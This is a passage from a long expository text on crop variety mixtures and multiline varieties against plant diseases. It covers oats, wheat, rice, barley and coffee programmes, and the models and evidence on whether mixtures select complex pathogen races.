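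Soil-borne pathogens often go through few cycles of infection in a season, so the effect of dilution has little time to compound. In three studies of eyespot, a stem disease of wheat, the best mixture reduced severity by 13 percent, and the other effects were smaller and not statistically significant. Sugar beet is an exception. Where root rot caused by *Rhizoctonia solani* was present, mixtures containing one-sixth to one-third of a highly resistant but lower-yielding variety produced more than the susceptible variety alone. Without the disease, they yielded about the same. Michigan growers were rapidly adopting these mixtures when Mundt wrote.

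When insects spread a disease, the effect of mixing plants depends on how long the insects must feed to transmit it. Aphids have to feed on oats for several hours to pass on yellow dwarf virus. In an equal mixture of susceptible and resistant oats, they moved more often and stayed on each plant for less time, and infection fell to about the level of the resistant variety. Leafhoppers can transmit corn stunt, a bacterial disease, much faster. Growing beans among the corn greatly reduced the number of leafhoppers but not the disease, probably because the remaining insects moved more often and each infected more plants.

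## Multiline varieties of oats, wheat, rice and coffee

A multiline lets a farmer mix resistance genes without mixing heights, ripening dates and grain qualities. Neal Jensen, an oat breeder at Cornell University, proposed such varieties in 1952. Norman Borlaug, then breeding wheat in Mexico, proposed a plan for wheat multilines in 1953. According to FAO, the approach arose from frustration with the repeated failure of major resistance genes.

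American oat growers had good reason to share that frustration. In the 1940s breeders released many oats with *Pc2*, a crown rust resistance gene from a South American variety called Victoria. *Breeding oat for resistance to the crown rust pathogen Puccinia coronata* recounts that these oats then succumbed to another fungal disease, now called Victoria blight, because *Pc2* or a gene very close to it makes plants susceptible. Losses ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Many growers switched to oats with resistance from another variety, Bond, but by 1953 new races of crown rust had made that resistance almost useless too.

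Jensen wanted breeders to blend lines that looked alike but differed genetically, and to change the blend when necessary. Borlaug planned to create the lines by moving different resistance genes into one good wheat variety.

### How breeders build a multiline

Suppose a popular wheat lacks the resistance gene R1, but a low-yielding wheat carries it. A breeder can transfer the gene by backcrossing, the method corn breeders used with Texas cytoplasm. The breeder crosses the two wheats, then crosses the offspring with the popular wheat again for several generations. After *n* backcrosses, the popular parent's share of the genes is on average 1 − (1/2)<sup>*n*+1</sup>, which is 75 percent after one backcross and 99.2 percent after six. Genes close to R1 on the chromosome tend to be inherited with it, so a line can keep an unwanted trait even after many backcrosses.

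Only about half the offspring of each backcross inherit R1, so the breeder infects the seedlings with a race that R1 stops and keeps the healthy ones. After the last backcross, the plants pollinate themselves and the breeder selects a line that breeds true for R1. The breeder adds R2, R3 and so on to other lines in the same way.

The breeder must then check that each line resembles the parent. Breeders in Japan's Miyagi Prefecture began backcrossing blast resistance genes into the rice variety Sasanishiki in 1977 and had nine lines by 1986. *Breeding of a Blast Resistant Multiline Variety of Rice, Sasanishiki BL* (Abe 2004) reports that only four were similar enough to Sasanishiki to be registered in 1994. Three others needed more backcrossing, and the last did not qualify until 2002.

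An official agency usually grows the lines of a multiline separately, blends their seed and passes the blend to seed growers to multiply. Mundt notes that some multilines have contained 8 to 12 lines, whereas mixtures of ordinary varieties seldom have more than four. The agency can replace a line when a new race of the pathogen overcomes its resistance, but farmers do not receive the new blend immediately. In Niigata Prefecture, which grows the largest rice multiline, multiplying the seed takes two years, so officials have to choose the lines at least two years ahead.

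### Clean crops and dirty crops

Breeders have disagreed about how much disease a multiline should tolerate. In the clean-crop approach, every component resists all the races present, and the breeder withdraws a component soon after a race overcomes it. Farmers see very little disease, but the breeder needs a steady supply of fully effective genes. In the dirty-crop approach, each component resists only some of the races, so each race can infect some of the plants. Some disease remains, but breeders can use genes that would no longer protect a uniform crop.

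Supporters of the dirty crop also hoped that it would weaken selection for complex races. If extra virulence makes a race reproduce more slowly, simple races that each infect one component should stay common. *Multiline varieties and disease control* (1978) used mathematical models to determine when this would happen.

Suppose a multiline has *n* equally common components, each with a different resistance gene, and each unneeded virulence reduces a race's reproduction on a plant by a fraction *s*. A race with *k* virulences can infect *k* of the *n* components but has *k* − 1 unneeded virulences on each, so its growth is proportional to *k*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>. A second virulence doubles the number of plants the race can infect, so simple races predominate only if *s* is greater than 1/2. If *s* is less than 1/*n*, the race that can infect every component grows fastest.

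With ten components, a super-race would therefore take over if each unneeded virulence reduced fitness by less than 10 percent. If the reduction were 20 percent, races with four or five virulences would do best. According to the 1978 analysis, dirty crops would give stable control only in limited and relatively rare circumstances, and Mundt thinks there is only very weak evidence that virulence generally reduces fitness.

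Breeders can make a multiline harder for a pathogen to overcome by giving each component two resistance genes. Marshall and Burdon (1981) modeled this option in *Multiline Varieties and Disease Control. III*. If three components carry the gene pairs AB, AC and BC, a race needs three virulences to infect all of them. If they carry AB, CD and EF, it needs six, but the breeder has to find twice as many genes.

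A multiline's success also depends heavily on how well breeders maintain it. Fleming and Person (1978), in *Disease control through use of multilines*, found that neither multilines nor uniform crops were always the better way to use resistance genes. In their model, the better choice depended partly on how ready the breeder was to change the composition.

### Wheat in Colombia, India and Washington State

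Breeders in Colombia released the first multiline wheat, Miramar 63, in 1963. It was a clean crop, meaning that all ten of its lines resisted the local races of yellow rust and stem rust. Within about two years, stem rust could attack two of the lines. The other eight were still resistant, whereas a uniform variety based on either of the failed lines would have been susceptible in every field. The breeders dropped the two lines, added new ones and released the result as Miramar 65.

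After rust overcame the resistance of Kalyansona, a short-strawed wheat of the Green Revolution, Indian breeders used it as the parent for several multilines. They released these, including KSML 3 and MLKS 11, in the late 1970s, but newer wheats were already replacing Kalyansona and the multilines never covered a large area. In 1982, breeders in Washington State released Crew, a blend of ten lines of club wheat, which has compact ears and soft grain for cakes and biscuits. They designed it mainly to control yellow rust. A second club wheat multiline, Rely, followed in the early 1990s, so breeders pursued multilines for longer in Washington than in India.

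### The Iowa oats

Iowa's oat breeders took the dirty approach against crown rust. They faced races that could increase by 50 percent a day in late June, according to *Breeding Multiline Oat Varieties for Iowa* (Browning, Frey and Grindeland, 1964). At that rate, rust increases almost 300-fold in two weeks. In *New Multiline Oats* (1970), Frey, Browning and Grindeland reported early results from what they called the first multiline oats in the world.

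The breeders released fourteen multilines in the 1960s and 1970s, in an early-ripening E series and a midseason M series, and later added one called Webster. Each contained 7 to 12 lines made with six backcrosses. In the 1970s the multilines covered up to 400,000 hectares in Iowa, and nobody reported losses from rust. This is weak evidence of how much disease they prevented, because there were no comparable fields of uniform oats. It is still a good record, since a resistant oat variety often lasts five years or less, according to *Crown Rust Development and Selection for Virulence in Puccinia coronata* (Carson, 2009).

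Growers nevertheless became dissatisfied with the E series, and it was discontinued. Webster remained in use in Minnesota into the 1990s. During the 1980s and 1990s, virulence against some of the multilines' resistance genes rose in parts of the United States. The oat researcher Kurt Leonard suspected that other breeders had taken single lines out of Webster and used their genes in uniform varieties. If so, the genes lost the protection of the mixture because anyone could breed from its components.

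Carson tested one of the old multilines, E77, from 2004 to 2006 in a Minnesota nursery full of buckthorn, the shrub on which crown rust reproduces sexually. By then, the local rust population could readily infect seven of its ten lines. E77 still had 31 to 36 percent less disease over the season than the weighted average of its lines grown separately. Carson thought this reduction too small to be of much practical use, but described the nursery as a possible worst case. Three of the lines grown alone had less rust than the multiline in 2005 and 2006, and the best had less than half as much, so a farmer who knew in advance which line would hold up would have done better to sow it alone.

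By the end of the 2006 season, 30 percent of the rust samples from E77 could infect all ten lines. The trial does not show how a maintained multiline would have performed, because nobody had changed E77's components since the 1970s. New genes are also hard to find. Practical Farmers of Iowa (2007) warned that breeders were running out of resistance genes in wild oats. The Agricultural Research Service's *New Oat Ready for Active Duty Against Crown Rust Disease* (2024) has since announced two more lines for breeders to cross with commercial oats.

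### Sasanishiki BL and Koshihikari BL

Sasanishiki BL reached farmers in Miyagi in 1995 and covered 5,454 hectares by 1997. Farmers sprayed it against blast once a year, at heading, compared with several times for ordinary varieties. Even so, it had less leaf blast in almost every field that researchers compared in 1995.

The multiline soon changed the local blast population. In 1996, race 037, which could infect two of the three components, made up 58 of 110 samples from Sasanishiki BL but 2 of 66 from neighboring ordinary rice. The next year, officials cut those two components from 60 percent of the blend to 20 percent and added a fourth component. Surveyors found race 037 at 15 of 39 sites in 1996 and at 2 of 25 in 1998. Abe thought the new blend might explain the decline.

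Koshihikari, the main rice variety in Niigata, Japan's best-known rice region, is highly susceptible to blast. Shigeyama (2018), in *コシヒカリ新潟BLの開発とその利用*, reports that blast destroyed 64,900 tons of rice in the prefecture in the cold summer of 1976, and that growers later needed at least two or three fungicide treatments a year. Breeders made seven resistant versions of Koshihikari with five to seven backcrosses each. After trials in more than 1,200 fields, the prefecture converted all 94,000 hectares of its Koshihikari to the multiline Koshihikari BL in 2005.

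Koshihikari BL combines features of clean and dirty crops. Each year, 30 percent of the seed comes from two lines that common races can infect, and the other 70 percent comes from two of five resistant lines, which officials replace every two or three years (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022, *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*). The susceptible plants support the common races, which compete with any new race able to infect the resistant lines. To choose the lines, officials collect diseased rice from across the prefecture and identify the races by testing them on 12 rice varieties with known resistance genes.

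The average occurrence of leaf blast fell from 46.1 percent in the ten years before the change to 9.5 percent from 2005 to 2019, and that of panicle blast fell from 52.9 to 9.6 percent. Because the study had no control region, weather or better seed hygiene could have caused some of this decline. Mixing may also explain less of it than it appears to. With 70 percent of the plants resistant to most local races, blast would be expected to fall by about 70 percent even if the remaining plants gained no protection from their neighbors.

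The size of the reduction in fungicide use is uncertain. Ishikawa and colleagues report a reduction of two-thirds in their abstract but about one-third in the text. Kobayashi, Hori and colleagues (2018), in *Koshihikari*, report a 25 percent reduction in pesticide use.

The resistance has also lasted, whereas single genes against blast can fail within a few years. Ishikawa, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of durability of true resistance to rice blast in Koshihikari multiline*, followed several areas where races had begun to infect the resistant lines. These races increased while their host lines made up a large share of the blend and declined markedly after officials replaced those lines. Surveyors could no longer find the races after two or three years with few suitable hosts, even when the old lines returned. By then the multiline had controlled blast for 18 years.

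### Coffee in Colombia

Coffee rust, a leaf disease, reached Colombia in 1983. The national coffee research center had released the variety Colombia the year before in preparation. Its breeders crossed Caturra, a short, productive but susceptible coffee, with the Timor Hybrid, a natural cross between arabica and robusta coffee that carries several resistance genes. They selected the best descendants for several generations and blended their seed. Castillo, released in 2005, came from further selection within the same cross. Both varieties are composites of related lines rather than strict multilines, because the breeders did not use repeated backcrossing to make the lines nearly identical.

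Mundt counted 350,000 hectares of such coffee in 2002 but described the program as a precaution against a disease that had not yet arrived, and said nobody could evaluate its effect. A severe epidemic that began in 2008 did most of its damage to Caturra and other susceptible coffees, and many growers replanted with Castillo. The pattern of damage shows that the resistance worked, but not how much the blending contributed. Correcting a failed blend would take much longer in coffee than in rice, since coffee trees stay in the ground for many years.

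### When the parent variety falls behind

Backcrossing reproduces the parent, including its yield, while other breeders continue to improve their varieties. If new varieties gain 1 percent in yield each year, a parent is almost 8 percent behind the newest after eight years of backcrossing and testing. Carson gives average losses to crown rust from 1996 to 2005 of 2.2 percent in the upper Midwest and 3.2 percent in Texas and Louisiana. At those rates, an oat grower would lose more yield from using the old parent than from the disease in an average year. The comparison somewhat understates the value of multilines, because losses would have been higher if growers had not already been using resistant varieties. Losses can also be far higher in a bad year, as in Louisiana in 1997, when rust reduced the crop by 20 percent.

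The parent variety of a multiline can also lose its market. Sasanishiki was one of Japan's most popular rice varieties when breeders began work on a multiline version in 1977, but it was already losing favor when they released Sasanishiki BL 17 years later. By 2002 the multiline covered only 524 hectares, although it had not failed against blast. Abe called the risk of an outdated parent the biggest problem of multiline varieties.

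Koshihikari dates from 1956, but its age did not make it a poor choice for a multiline. Japanese shoppers value its soft, sticky texture and recognize the name, so a new rice with a higher yield is not necessarily worth more to a farmer. Koshihikari has covered more land than any other Japanese rice since 1979 and still had 36.2 percent of the total in 2016. The multiline, Koshihikari BL, needed to taste the same and sell under the same name. Ishizaki, Matsui and Harasawa (2005) found no significant differences between it and Koshihikari in yield, ripening date or eating quality. Niigata also restricted the seed to its own farmers, and buyers can use DNA tests to distinguish Koshihikari BL from Koshihikari grown elsewhere.

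The parent variety, Koshihikari, now suffers from poor grain quality in hot summers. The Niigata Agricultural Research Institute's *生産と加工の現場ニーズに応える多様な水稲優良品種の開発と普及* reports that only 4.7 percent of the prefecture's Koshihikari made the top grade in the extreme heat of 2023, against 94.7 percent of a newer variety, Shinnosuke. By then, Koshihikari's share of Niigata's rice land had fallen to 63 percent, from 82 percent in 2001. However, the prefecture's *農業技術情報 アグリオン 第226号* was still advising farmers on fertilizing the multiline in July 2026.

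DNA markers can shorten the delay. A breeder tests the seedlings' DNA for the resistance gene instead of infecting them, then uses markers across the genome to pick the plants that have inherited most from the parent. Two or three backcrosses may then be enough instead of six. Markers can also identify genes that infection tests miss. Abe could not tell whether one Sasanishiki line had kept a second resistance gene from its parent, because no available blast race would have revealed it.

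Quality can still be hard to recover. *Marker-assisted introgression of three dominant blast resistance genes* describes transferring three genes into Mushk Budji, an aromatic rice. After two backcrosses, plants had grains about as long as Mushk Budji's. However, the finished lines contained 15.2 to 19.4 percent amylose, a starch that makes cooked rice firmer, compared with 14.1 percent in Mushk Budji. That difference could matter a great deal for a rice sold on its texture. Markers also do not shorten field trials or the two years that Niigata needs to multiply a new blend.

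Mundt reports that growers and breeders have generally moved from multilines to mixtures of ordinary varieties. Mixtures need no backcrossing, and a farmer can add a better variety as soon as it comes on the market. Multilines remain useful where buyers insist on a uniform product or strongly prefer one parent, as they do with Koshihikari rice.

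## Barley mixtures against powdery mildew, and the evolution of complex races

Martin Wolfe, a plant pathologist at the Plant Breeding Institute in Cambridge, England, thought farmers could get most of the benefit of a multiline by mixing varieties they already grew. He worked mainly on powdery mildew of barley, a fungus that spreads over the leaves as a white film and draws nutrients from them. Breeders had used many resistance genes against it, so a mixture of ordinary barley varieties could contain several.

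Wolfe (2024), in *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice*, a collection of articles written around 1997, writes that multilines are slow and difficult to breed and often not legally acceptable. Their lines may also differ less in disease resistance than ordinary varieties do. A farmer or seed merchant can blend existing varieties cheaply and change the blend before the pathogen adapts to it. The main disadvantage of these mixtures is that the buyer may not accept the grain.

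### British field trials

In 1981 Wolfe published results for four mixtures, each of three spring barley varieties, and for the same varieties in pure stands. Some plots received a mildew fungicide. Skadow and Zimmermann (1987), in *Krankheiten und ihre Bekämpfung*, reproduce the averages:

| Crop | Leaf area with mildew | Yield (tons per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure stands, unsprayed | 19.1 percent | 4.6 |
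| Pure stands, sprayed | 9.2 percent | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, unsprayed | 9.9 percent | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, sprayed | 4.1 percent | 5.2 |

Mixing the varieties reduced mildew and raised yield about as much as spraying them did. Spraying the mixtures more than halved the remaining mildew but raised yield by only 0.1 tons per hectare, and Wolfe concluded that the treatment was not worth its cost. These gains are relative to the average pure stand, so a farmer who knew which variety would do best might have gained less from mixing.

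Wolfe also tried to reduce the cost of fungicide by coating only some of the seed with it before sowing. Treating a third of the seed in a three-variety mixture exposes mildew to six kinds of plant instead of three, because each variety has both treated and untreated plants. In one trial, the mixture yielded 4.85 tons per hectare with untreated seed, 4.98 with a third of the seed treated and 5.15 with all of it treated. The middle yield did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the trial did not show whether partial treatment was worthwhile.

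A longer experiment compared four spring barleys with the four possible three-variety mixtures of them. Wolfe (1991), in *Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley*, reports that the mixtures consistently had less mildew, yielded more and varied less in yield than the pure stands. The yield advantage persisted even though races able to attack more than one variety in each mixture became more common among the spores that blew in.

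Not every barley mixture reduces mildew. Newton and Thomas (1993), in *The Interaction of Either an Effective or a Defeated Major Gene*, combined two partially resistant barleys with a third that had either complete resistance or a defeated major gene. These mixtures yielded more than the average of their components but had no less mildew, and in one trial they had significantly more mildew. Partial resistance weakens the effect of dilution, which may explain why the mixtures did not reduce mildew, but the extra yield must have come from something other than mildew control.

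### The East German program

In the late 1970s, East Germany's spring barley went through a rapid boom-and-bust cycle. Farmers grew almost nothing but a few high-yielding varieties with similar resistance, first Trumpf and Nadja, then Lada, Grit and Gerlinde. Mildew overcame each group in turn, faster than before. Skadow and Zimmermann report that the trend yield in field trials fell from 8.1 tons per hectare in 1979 to 7.4 in 1981. The crop covered a fairly small area, but brewers at home and abroad depended on it for malt. Western fungicides were expensive, and mildew in Britain and elsewhere was already becoming resistant to some of them.

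Research on malting mixtures began in 1980. State institutes, the variety office, the seed enterprise and the brewing industry jointly studied yield, brewing quality and seed production. According to Wolfe, malting succeeded because the breeders released only varieties of high malting quality and carefully matched the varieties in each mixture. Each mixture contained equal parts of four or five varieties. New varieties were to be grown only in mixtures, so that their resistance would last longer.

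Mixtures went into general use in 1985 on 135,000 hectares, a third of the spring barley area. Their share rose to 46 percent in 1986, and planners expected about 60 percent in 1987. By 1990 they covered 360,000 hectares, or 92 percent of the area, according to Mundt. Over the decade, the share of barley fields with severe mildew fell from about 50 percent to 10 percent, and the share that farmers sprayed with fungicide fell by about two-thirds. National yields stayed high, and much of the crop went to Western Europe.

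The table shows the mixtures that Skadow and Zimmermann describe and the share of the spring barley area planned for each in 1987. *Mla12* and *Mla13* are major resistance genes, and *mlo* gives durable resistance that mildew has never overcome on a large scale.

| Mixture | Share of area | Variety with *mlo* | With *Mla13* | With *Mla12* | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ami | 17 percent | Salome | Femina | Nebi | Ilka, Dorina |
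| Bemi | 5 percent | Salome | Defra | Nebi | Dera |
| Cemi | 23 percent | Salome | Defra | Nebi | Ilka |
| Demi | 15 percent | Salome | Femina | Maresi | Ilka |

Cemi and Demi have only two varieties in common but almost the same resistance, so switching from one to the other would have made little difference to mildew. Skadow and Zimmermann criticized this similarity, and warned that assigning each mixture to particular regions created large areas with uniform resistance. The program later grew to eight mixtures with 19 varieties, but Wolfe still found far more diversity of varieties than of resistance genes.

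A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the large fall in mildew came from mixing. The *mlo* variety Salome entered use in 1982, and Skadow and Zimmermann date the first improvement to its approval, three years before the mixtures spread nationwide. Based on the areas planned for 1987, Salome made up nearly a quarter of all the plants in mixtures. Mildew could barely infect Salome, whether it was grown in a mixture or alone. Several other varieties in the mixtures were new, and their resistance still largely worked. Favorable weather and better farming also contributed to the rise in yields. A proper test would have required a comparison with regions that grew the same varieties in separate fields during the same years.

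Mundt notes that neighboring countries, which did not use mixtures, had no similar fall in mildew, so regional weather was probably not the main cause. More spraying cannot have been the cause, because spraying declined. That decline is hard to interpret, since the cost of Western fungicides gave the state a separate reason to restrict their use. In 1987, Skadow and Zimmermann complained that farmers often sprayed at the first sign of mildew, whether the field was a mixture or a pure stand. Wolfe's British trials make it plausible that mixing caused a substantial part of the fall in mildew, but its effect cannot be separated from that of *mlo* in the national figures.

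The program ended with German reunification in 1990, although the mixtures were still controlling mildew. Maltsters' preference for single named varieties had more influence in the new market, where no state body coordinated breeders, seed producers and brewers. Farmers went back to pure stands, which Wolfe says required far more fungicide and an excessive reliance on *mlo*.

### Denmark and Poland

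Denmark first allowed the sale of spring barley mixtures in 1979, provided an official committee had approved them. According to the plant pathologist L. Munk, writing in Wolfe's collection, a mixture had to contain equal amounts of at least four officially listed varieties that ripened together, with at least three different sources of mildew resistance among them. The authorities approved six mixtures in 1981 and 49 for 1997. The 49 mixtures gave farmers less choice than it might seem, because 71 percent contained the variety Lamba and three-quarters contained a variety with *mlo*.

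Welling, Houmøller and Olsen, in *Sortsblandinger af vårbyg 1983*, found 50 to 70 percent less mildew in a four-variety mixture than in the average pure stand. Munk summarizes more than 230 sprayed and unsprayed advisory trials from 1979 to 1991. In the unsprayed trials, mixtures yielded 3 percent more than the average of their components. Mixtures had less mildew than their components in years of heavy infection, but about the same in years with little. The yield advantage shrank in the mid-1990s, probably because *mlo* and some other resistance genes in the components were still fully effective, which left little mildew for mixing to reduce.

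Mixtures occupied 6 to 15 percent of Denmark's spring barley area from 1980 to 1997, much less than in East Germany. Farmers grew malting barley only in pure stands, so the spread of malting varieties probably reduced the area of mixtures. Munk recorded 62,000 hectares of mixtures in 1996, 9.7 percent of the crop.

Polish farmers adopted barley mixtures widely in the 1990s, and by about 1997 grew them on 80,000 to 90,000 hectares. E. Gacek, of Poland's variety-testing center, reports in the same collection that most were for animal feed, though the center also recommended two spring malting mixtures. Before recommending a mixture, the center tested it beside its component varieties for three years at three or four sites. The plots were only 10 square meters, so spores drifting between them may have hidden part of the mixtures' advantage. Denmark and Poland relied on farmers to choose mixtures,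 and their programs continued after East Germany's had ended.

### The case for and against a super-race

Critics of mixtures feared that growing varieties with different resistance genes together would select a super-race able to overcome all of those genes. Such a race could infect every plant in the mixture, so dilution would not slow it. If it took over, farmers would lose several resistance genes at once.

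The main counterargument, as with dirty-crop multilines, was that unneeded virulence reduces a pathogen's fitness. Bronson (1981), in *The Influence of Unnecessary Virulence Genes on the Reproductive Fitness*, traces the idea to the plant pathologist J. E. Vanderplank, who called the effect stabilizing selection. In 1976 J. V. Groth published a simple model of super-races in multilines that weighed their wider choice of hosts against the loss of fitness from virulence. Mundt concludes that such models generally predict that complex races will eventually dominate, although this may take long enough for growers to respond.

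The fitness disadvantage of a virulent race may also disappear over time. Mundt describes J. E. Parlevliet's two-step explanation for why virulence is not generally linked to lower fitness. A new mutation to virulence often makes the pathogen less fit at first, but selection then favors changes in other genes that make up for the loss. Bacteria that lose fitness when they become resistant to antibiotics can recover it in the same way. Measurements of a race that has been common for years could therefore miss a disadvantage that slowed its early spread.

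A complex race can be at a disadvantage even if its virulence genes do not directly reduce its fitness. Mildew adapts to a variety's other genes as well as its resistance genes, so a specialized race may reproduce faster on its own variety than a complex race that keeps moving between varieties.

The autoinfection formula used earlier for epidemics shows how large this disadvantage must be. Suppose a mixture has *n* equally common components, and a different specialized race can infect each one. If *a* is again the fraction of spores that land on the plant that produced them, a specialized race multiplies by *R*(*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*) per cycle. A complex race can infect every plant but reproduces only *f* times as well as the specialist on each, so it multiplies by *fR*. It increases relative to the specialized races whenever *f* is greater than *a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*. The table gives this threshold.

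| Fraction of spores landing on the same plant (*a*) | Two components | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 9/10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In a three-component mixture with no autoinfection (spores infecting the plant that produced them), a complex race becomes more common relative to the specialists even if it reproduces only half as well. Its numbers are multiplied by 1.5 times as much as theirs in each cycle, so a race that starts with one spore for every thousand from the specialists catches up after about 17 cycles. If a quarter of the spores land on the plant that produced them, the advantage disappears.

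The same comparison shows that a mixture controls disease best when most spores leave the plant and land on varieties they cannot infect, but a complex race also has its greatest advantage under these conditions. Adding varieties to the mixture increases that advantage, although a race then needs more virulences to infect them all.

### Mildew races in barley mixtures

K. M. Chin and Wolfe published experiments in 1984 that supported the idea of specialization. They studied mildew that could overcome the resistance genes of two barley varieties, Hassan and Wing. They collected it from pure stands and from mixtures of the two, then tested it on both varieties in a greenhouse. Mildew from pure stands of Hassan infected Hassan more efficiently than Wing, and mildew from pure stands of Wing infected Wing more efficiently than Hassan. Mildew from mixtures was less efficient on both. The complex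 race was already present, but living in a mixture seems to have kept it from adapting fully to either variety.

Chin and Wolfe also found that complex races made up a larger share of the mildew in mixtures than in pure stands. A race's share can rise even as its numbers fall, so this is not necessarily evidence of an emerging super-race. Suppose a sample of leaves from a pure stand has 100 mildew colonies, 20 of them from a complex race, and an equal-sized sample from a mixture has 40 colonies, 15 of them from that race. The complex race's share is 37.5 percent in the mixture, compared with 20 percent in the pure stand, but it has five fewer colonies. In a three-variety mixture, Chin and Wolfe found that the most complex race had fewer colonies per shoot than in the pure stands. Its share had risen mainly because the mixture suppressed the simple races.

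Further evidence that dispersal matters came from Germany. Huang, Kranz and Welz (1994), in *Selection of pathotypes of Erysiphe-graminis f sp hordei*, sampled mildew every two weeks in pure stands and in mixtures of three barleys with different resistance, planted either at random or in alternating single rows. Mundt reports that selection for complex races was weaker in the row mixtures. This fits the calculation above, because a spore that travels a short distance is more likely to land on the variety it came from when that variety grows in rows.

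The East German program was a far larger test. After several years of mixtures, mildew that could overcome two of the three most commonly used resistance genes had increased as a share of the population, but its absolute frequency had not risen. Race complexity also increased in Czechoslovakia, where farmers did not grow mixtures. Mildew spores travel long distances, so some researchers attributed the East German trend to migration rather than to the mixtures. The Czechoslovak comparison makes it hard to blame mixtures for the whole increase, but spores could also have moved from East Germany to Czechoslovakia.

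The surveys lasted only a few years and could not test the worst case. Every mixture in the table above contained Salome, so a race had to overcome *mlo* to infect all the plants. A program that used only ordinary major genes would have given a super-race a better chance.

Mixtures can still reduce disease after mildew overcomes the resistance of one component. Braendle, Schaffner and colleagues studied Swiss barley after the resistance gene *Mla13* had failed (*DNA and virulence variation in a field population of Erysiphe graminis*, 1992). In a mixture that included a variety with this gene, most of the mildew could overcome it, but the mixture still had significantly less disease. Mundt cites a more demanding test in oats. Researchers infected a multiline with a crown rust race able to overcome all six of its resistance genes, and the multiline reduced disease as well as before. Dilution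 by major genes cannot account for that result, so other interactions must have contributed.

Race counts can also mislead because mildew strains with the same virulences may differ in many other genes. Newton, Hackett and Guy used DNA markers to find such variation in mildew from Scottish barley plots. Researchers therefore have to test several strains of a complex race to find out whether it will spread, since one strain may be unusually fit or unfit for reasons unrelated to virulence.

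J. A. Kolmer tried to remove this problem in a greenhouse experiment with wheat stem rust. He put the fungus through sexual reproduction to shuffle its genes, then grew it for 12 generations on three wheat multilines, each with five resistance genes. Races with three matching virulences increased strongly, but those with four or five stayed rare, below the frequency a mathematical model predicted. The same three virulences also increased on the susceptible parent wheat, where they were unnecessary. Selection had probably favored particular combinations of genes, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the multilines.

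### Septoria in wheat mixtures

French researchers studying Septoria tritici blotch of wheat recently asked a simpler question, whether a resistance gene loses effectiveness more slowly in a mixture. The gene, *Stb16q*, had recently begun to fail. In *Annual dynamics of Zymoseptoria tritici populations in wheat cultivar mixtures*, Orellana-Torrejon, Vidal and colleagues (2022) mixed a variety carrying it with a susceptible one in different proportions and followed the fungus through the season. Virulent strains could infect both varieties, while avirulent strains were largely confined to the susceptible one.

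The mixture that best controlled disease could differ from the one that best preserved the gene, although the optimal proportions were only slightly different. Orellana-Torrejon and colleagues also distinguished the number of virulent strains from their share of the population, as Chin and Wolfe had done for mildew. They could not tell which of the two more strongly affects how much virulence carries over to the next season.

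Septoria reproduces sexually on crop debris between seasons, which could mix the strains and erase any difference between fields. In a second study, *The impact of wheat cultivar mixtures on virulence dynamics in Zymoseptoria tritici*, Orellana-Torrejon, Vidal and colleagues (2022) grew 1,440 strains from sexually produced spores and tested whether each could overcome *Stb16q*. The spores came from the debris of pure stands and of mixtures in which one variety made up 25, 50 or 75 percent. The effect of mixing on virulence persisted after sexual reproduction, and the researchers concluded that mixtures could slow the loss of resistance over several years.

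This is encouraging evidence for protecting a single gene, but the experiment included only one resistance gene, so it does not show whether a mixture of several resistant varieties would select strains able to infect all of them. Variety blends may also have another benefit. In Danish research described in Farmers Weekly's *How variety blends can protect wheat against septoria*, they reduced the selection of Septoria strains that are less sensitive to fungicides.

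### Conditions in which complex races win

Complex races are most likely to spread when farmers grow one mixture with few components on most of the land for many years. The same strains then reproduce on the same varieties every season, and selection can gradually remove their initial disadvantages. Spores from neighboring fields do not slow this process, because they come from plants with the same resistance genes. When only a few farmers grow a mixture, spores from pure stands continually replenish the simple races.

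Lannou and Mundt found in computer simulations in the 1990s that specialization on individual varieties could greatly slow the rise of a complex race. Competition could also slow it, if a race's relative fitness depended on how crowded the leaves were, but the complex race still came to dominate. The models did not include chance losses. Few spores survive the winter or the gap between crops, so a new complex race may die out while it is still rare, even if it would have prospered once established.

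Weather and location can also change which race does best. Researchers followed yellow rust races for two years in five three-variety wheat mixtures at two sites in the United States. Races able to infect two of the three varieties often dominated at one site or in one year, but none did so at both sites in both years. Selection in barley mildew was more consistent between seasons, perhaps because sexual reproduction combines each virulence with many different sets of other genes.

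Growers can exploit these differences by changing mixtures over time and using different ones in neighboring areas, provided the resistance genes change too. Wolfe proposed a four-year rotation for barley in which farmers sow three of four varieties each year. They grow each variety for three consecutive years, then leave it out for one, and treat its seed with fungicide in the third year, when mildew has had the most time to adapt to it. Oregon wheat growers change their mixtures less formally, and some just add seed of a newly released variety to their existing blend.

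## Rice mixtures against blast in Yunnan

Farmers in Yunnan, a province in southwest China, planted two very different kinds of rice in separate rows and harvested each by hand, whereas European farmers harvested and sold their barley mixtures as a single crop. Zhu Youyong, a plant pathologist at Yunnan Agricultural University, tested the Yunnan practice on thousands of hectares with colleagues from the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) and other institutions. This is probably the best-known experiment on crop mixtures, and they published the results in *Nature* in August 2000.

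### From seed mixtures to rows

Chinese families serve glutinous (sticky) rice at festivals, and in the late 1990s it sold for almost twice the price of ordinary rice. Yunnan's traditional glutinous varieties are tall, fall over easily and are highly susceptible to blast, which thrives in the province's cool, wet climate. According to *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, farmers had to spray three to eight times a season to get a crop. They planted most of their land with modern hybrids, which are shorter, yield far more and carry genes for blast resistance.

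The project began in 1997 with two failures, which its members recount in Mew, Borromeo and Hardy's *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (2001). Christopher Mundt, then visiting IRRI, suggested mixing the seed, but farmers disliked the idea. The researchers then planted different varieties in a block of 15 small adjoining fields, and blast was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. In another village, farmers changed the design, planting one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid, and blast fell sharply. A few local farmers had been interplanting glutinous and hybrid rice in irregular patterns since about 1983.

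### The experiment of 1998 and 1999

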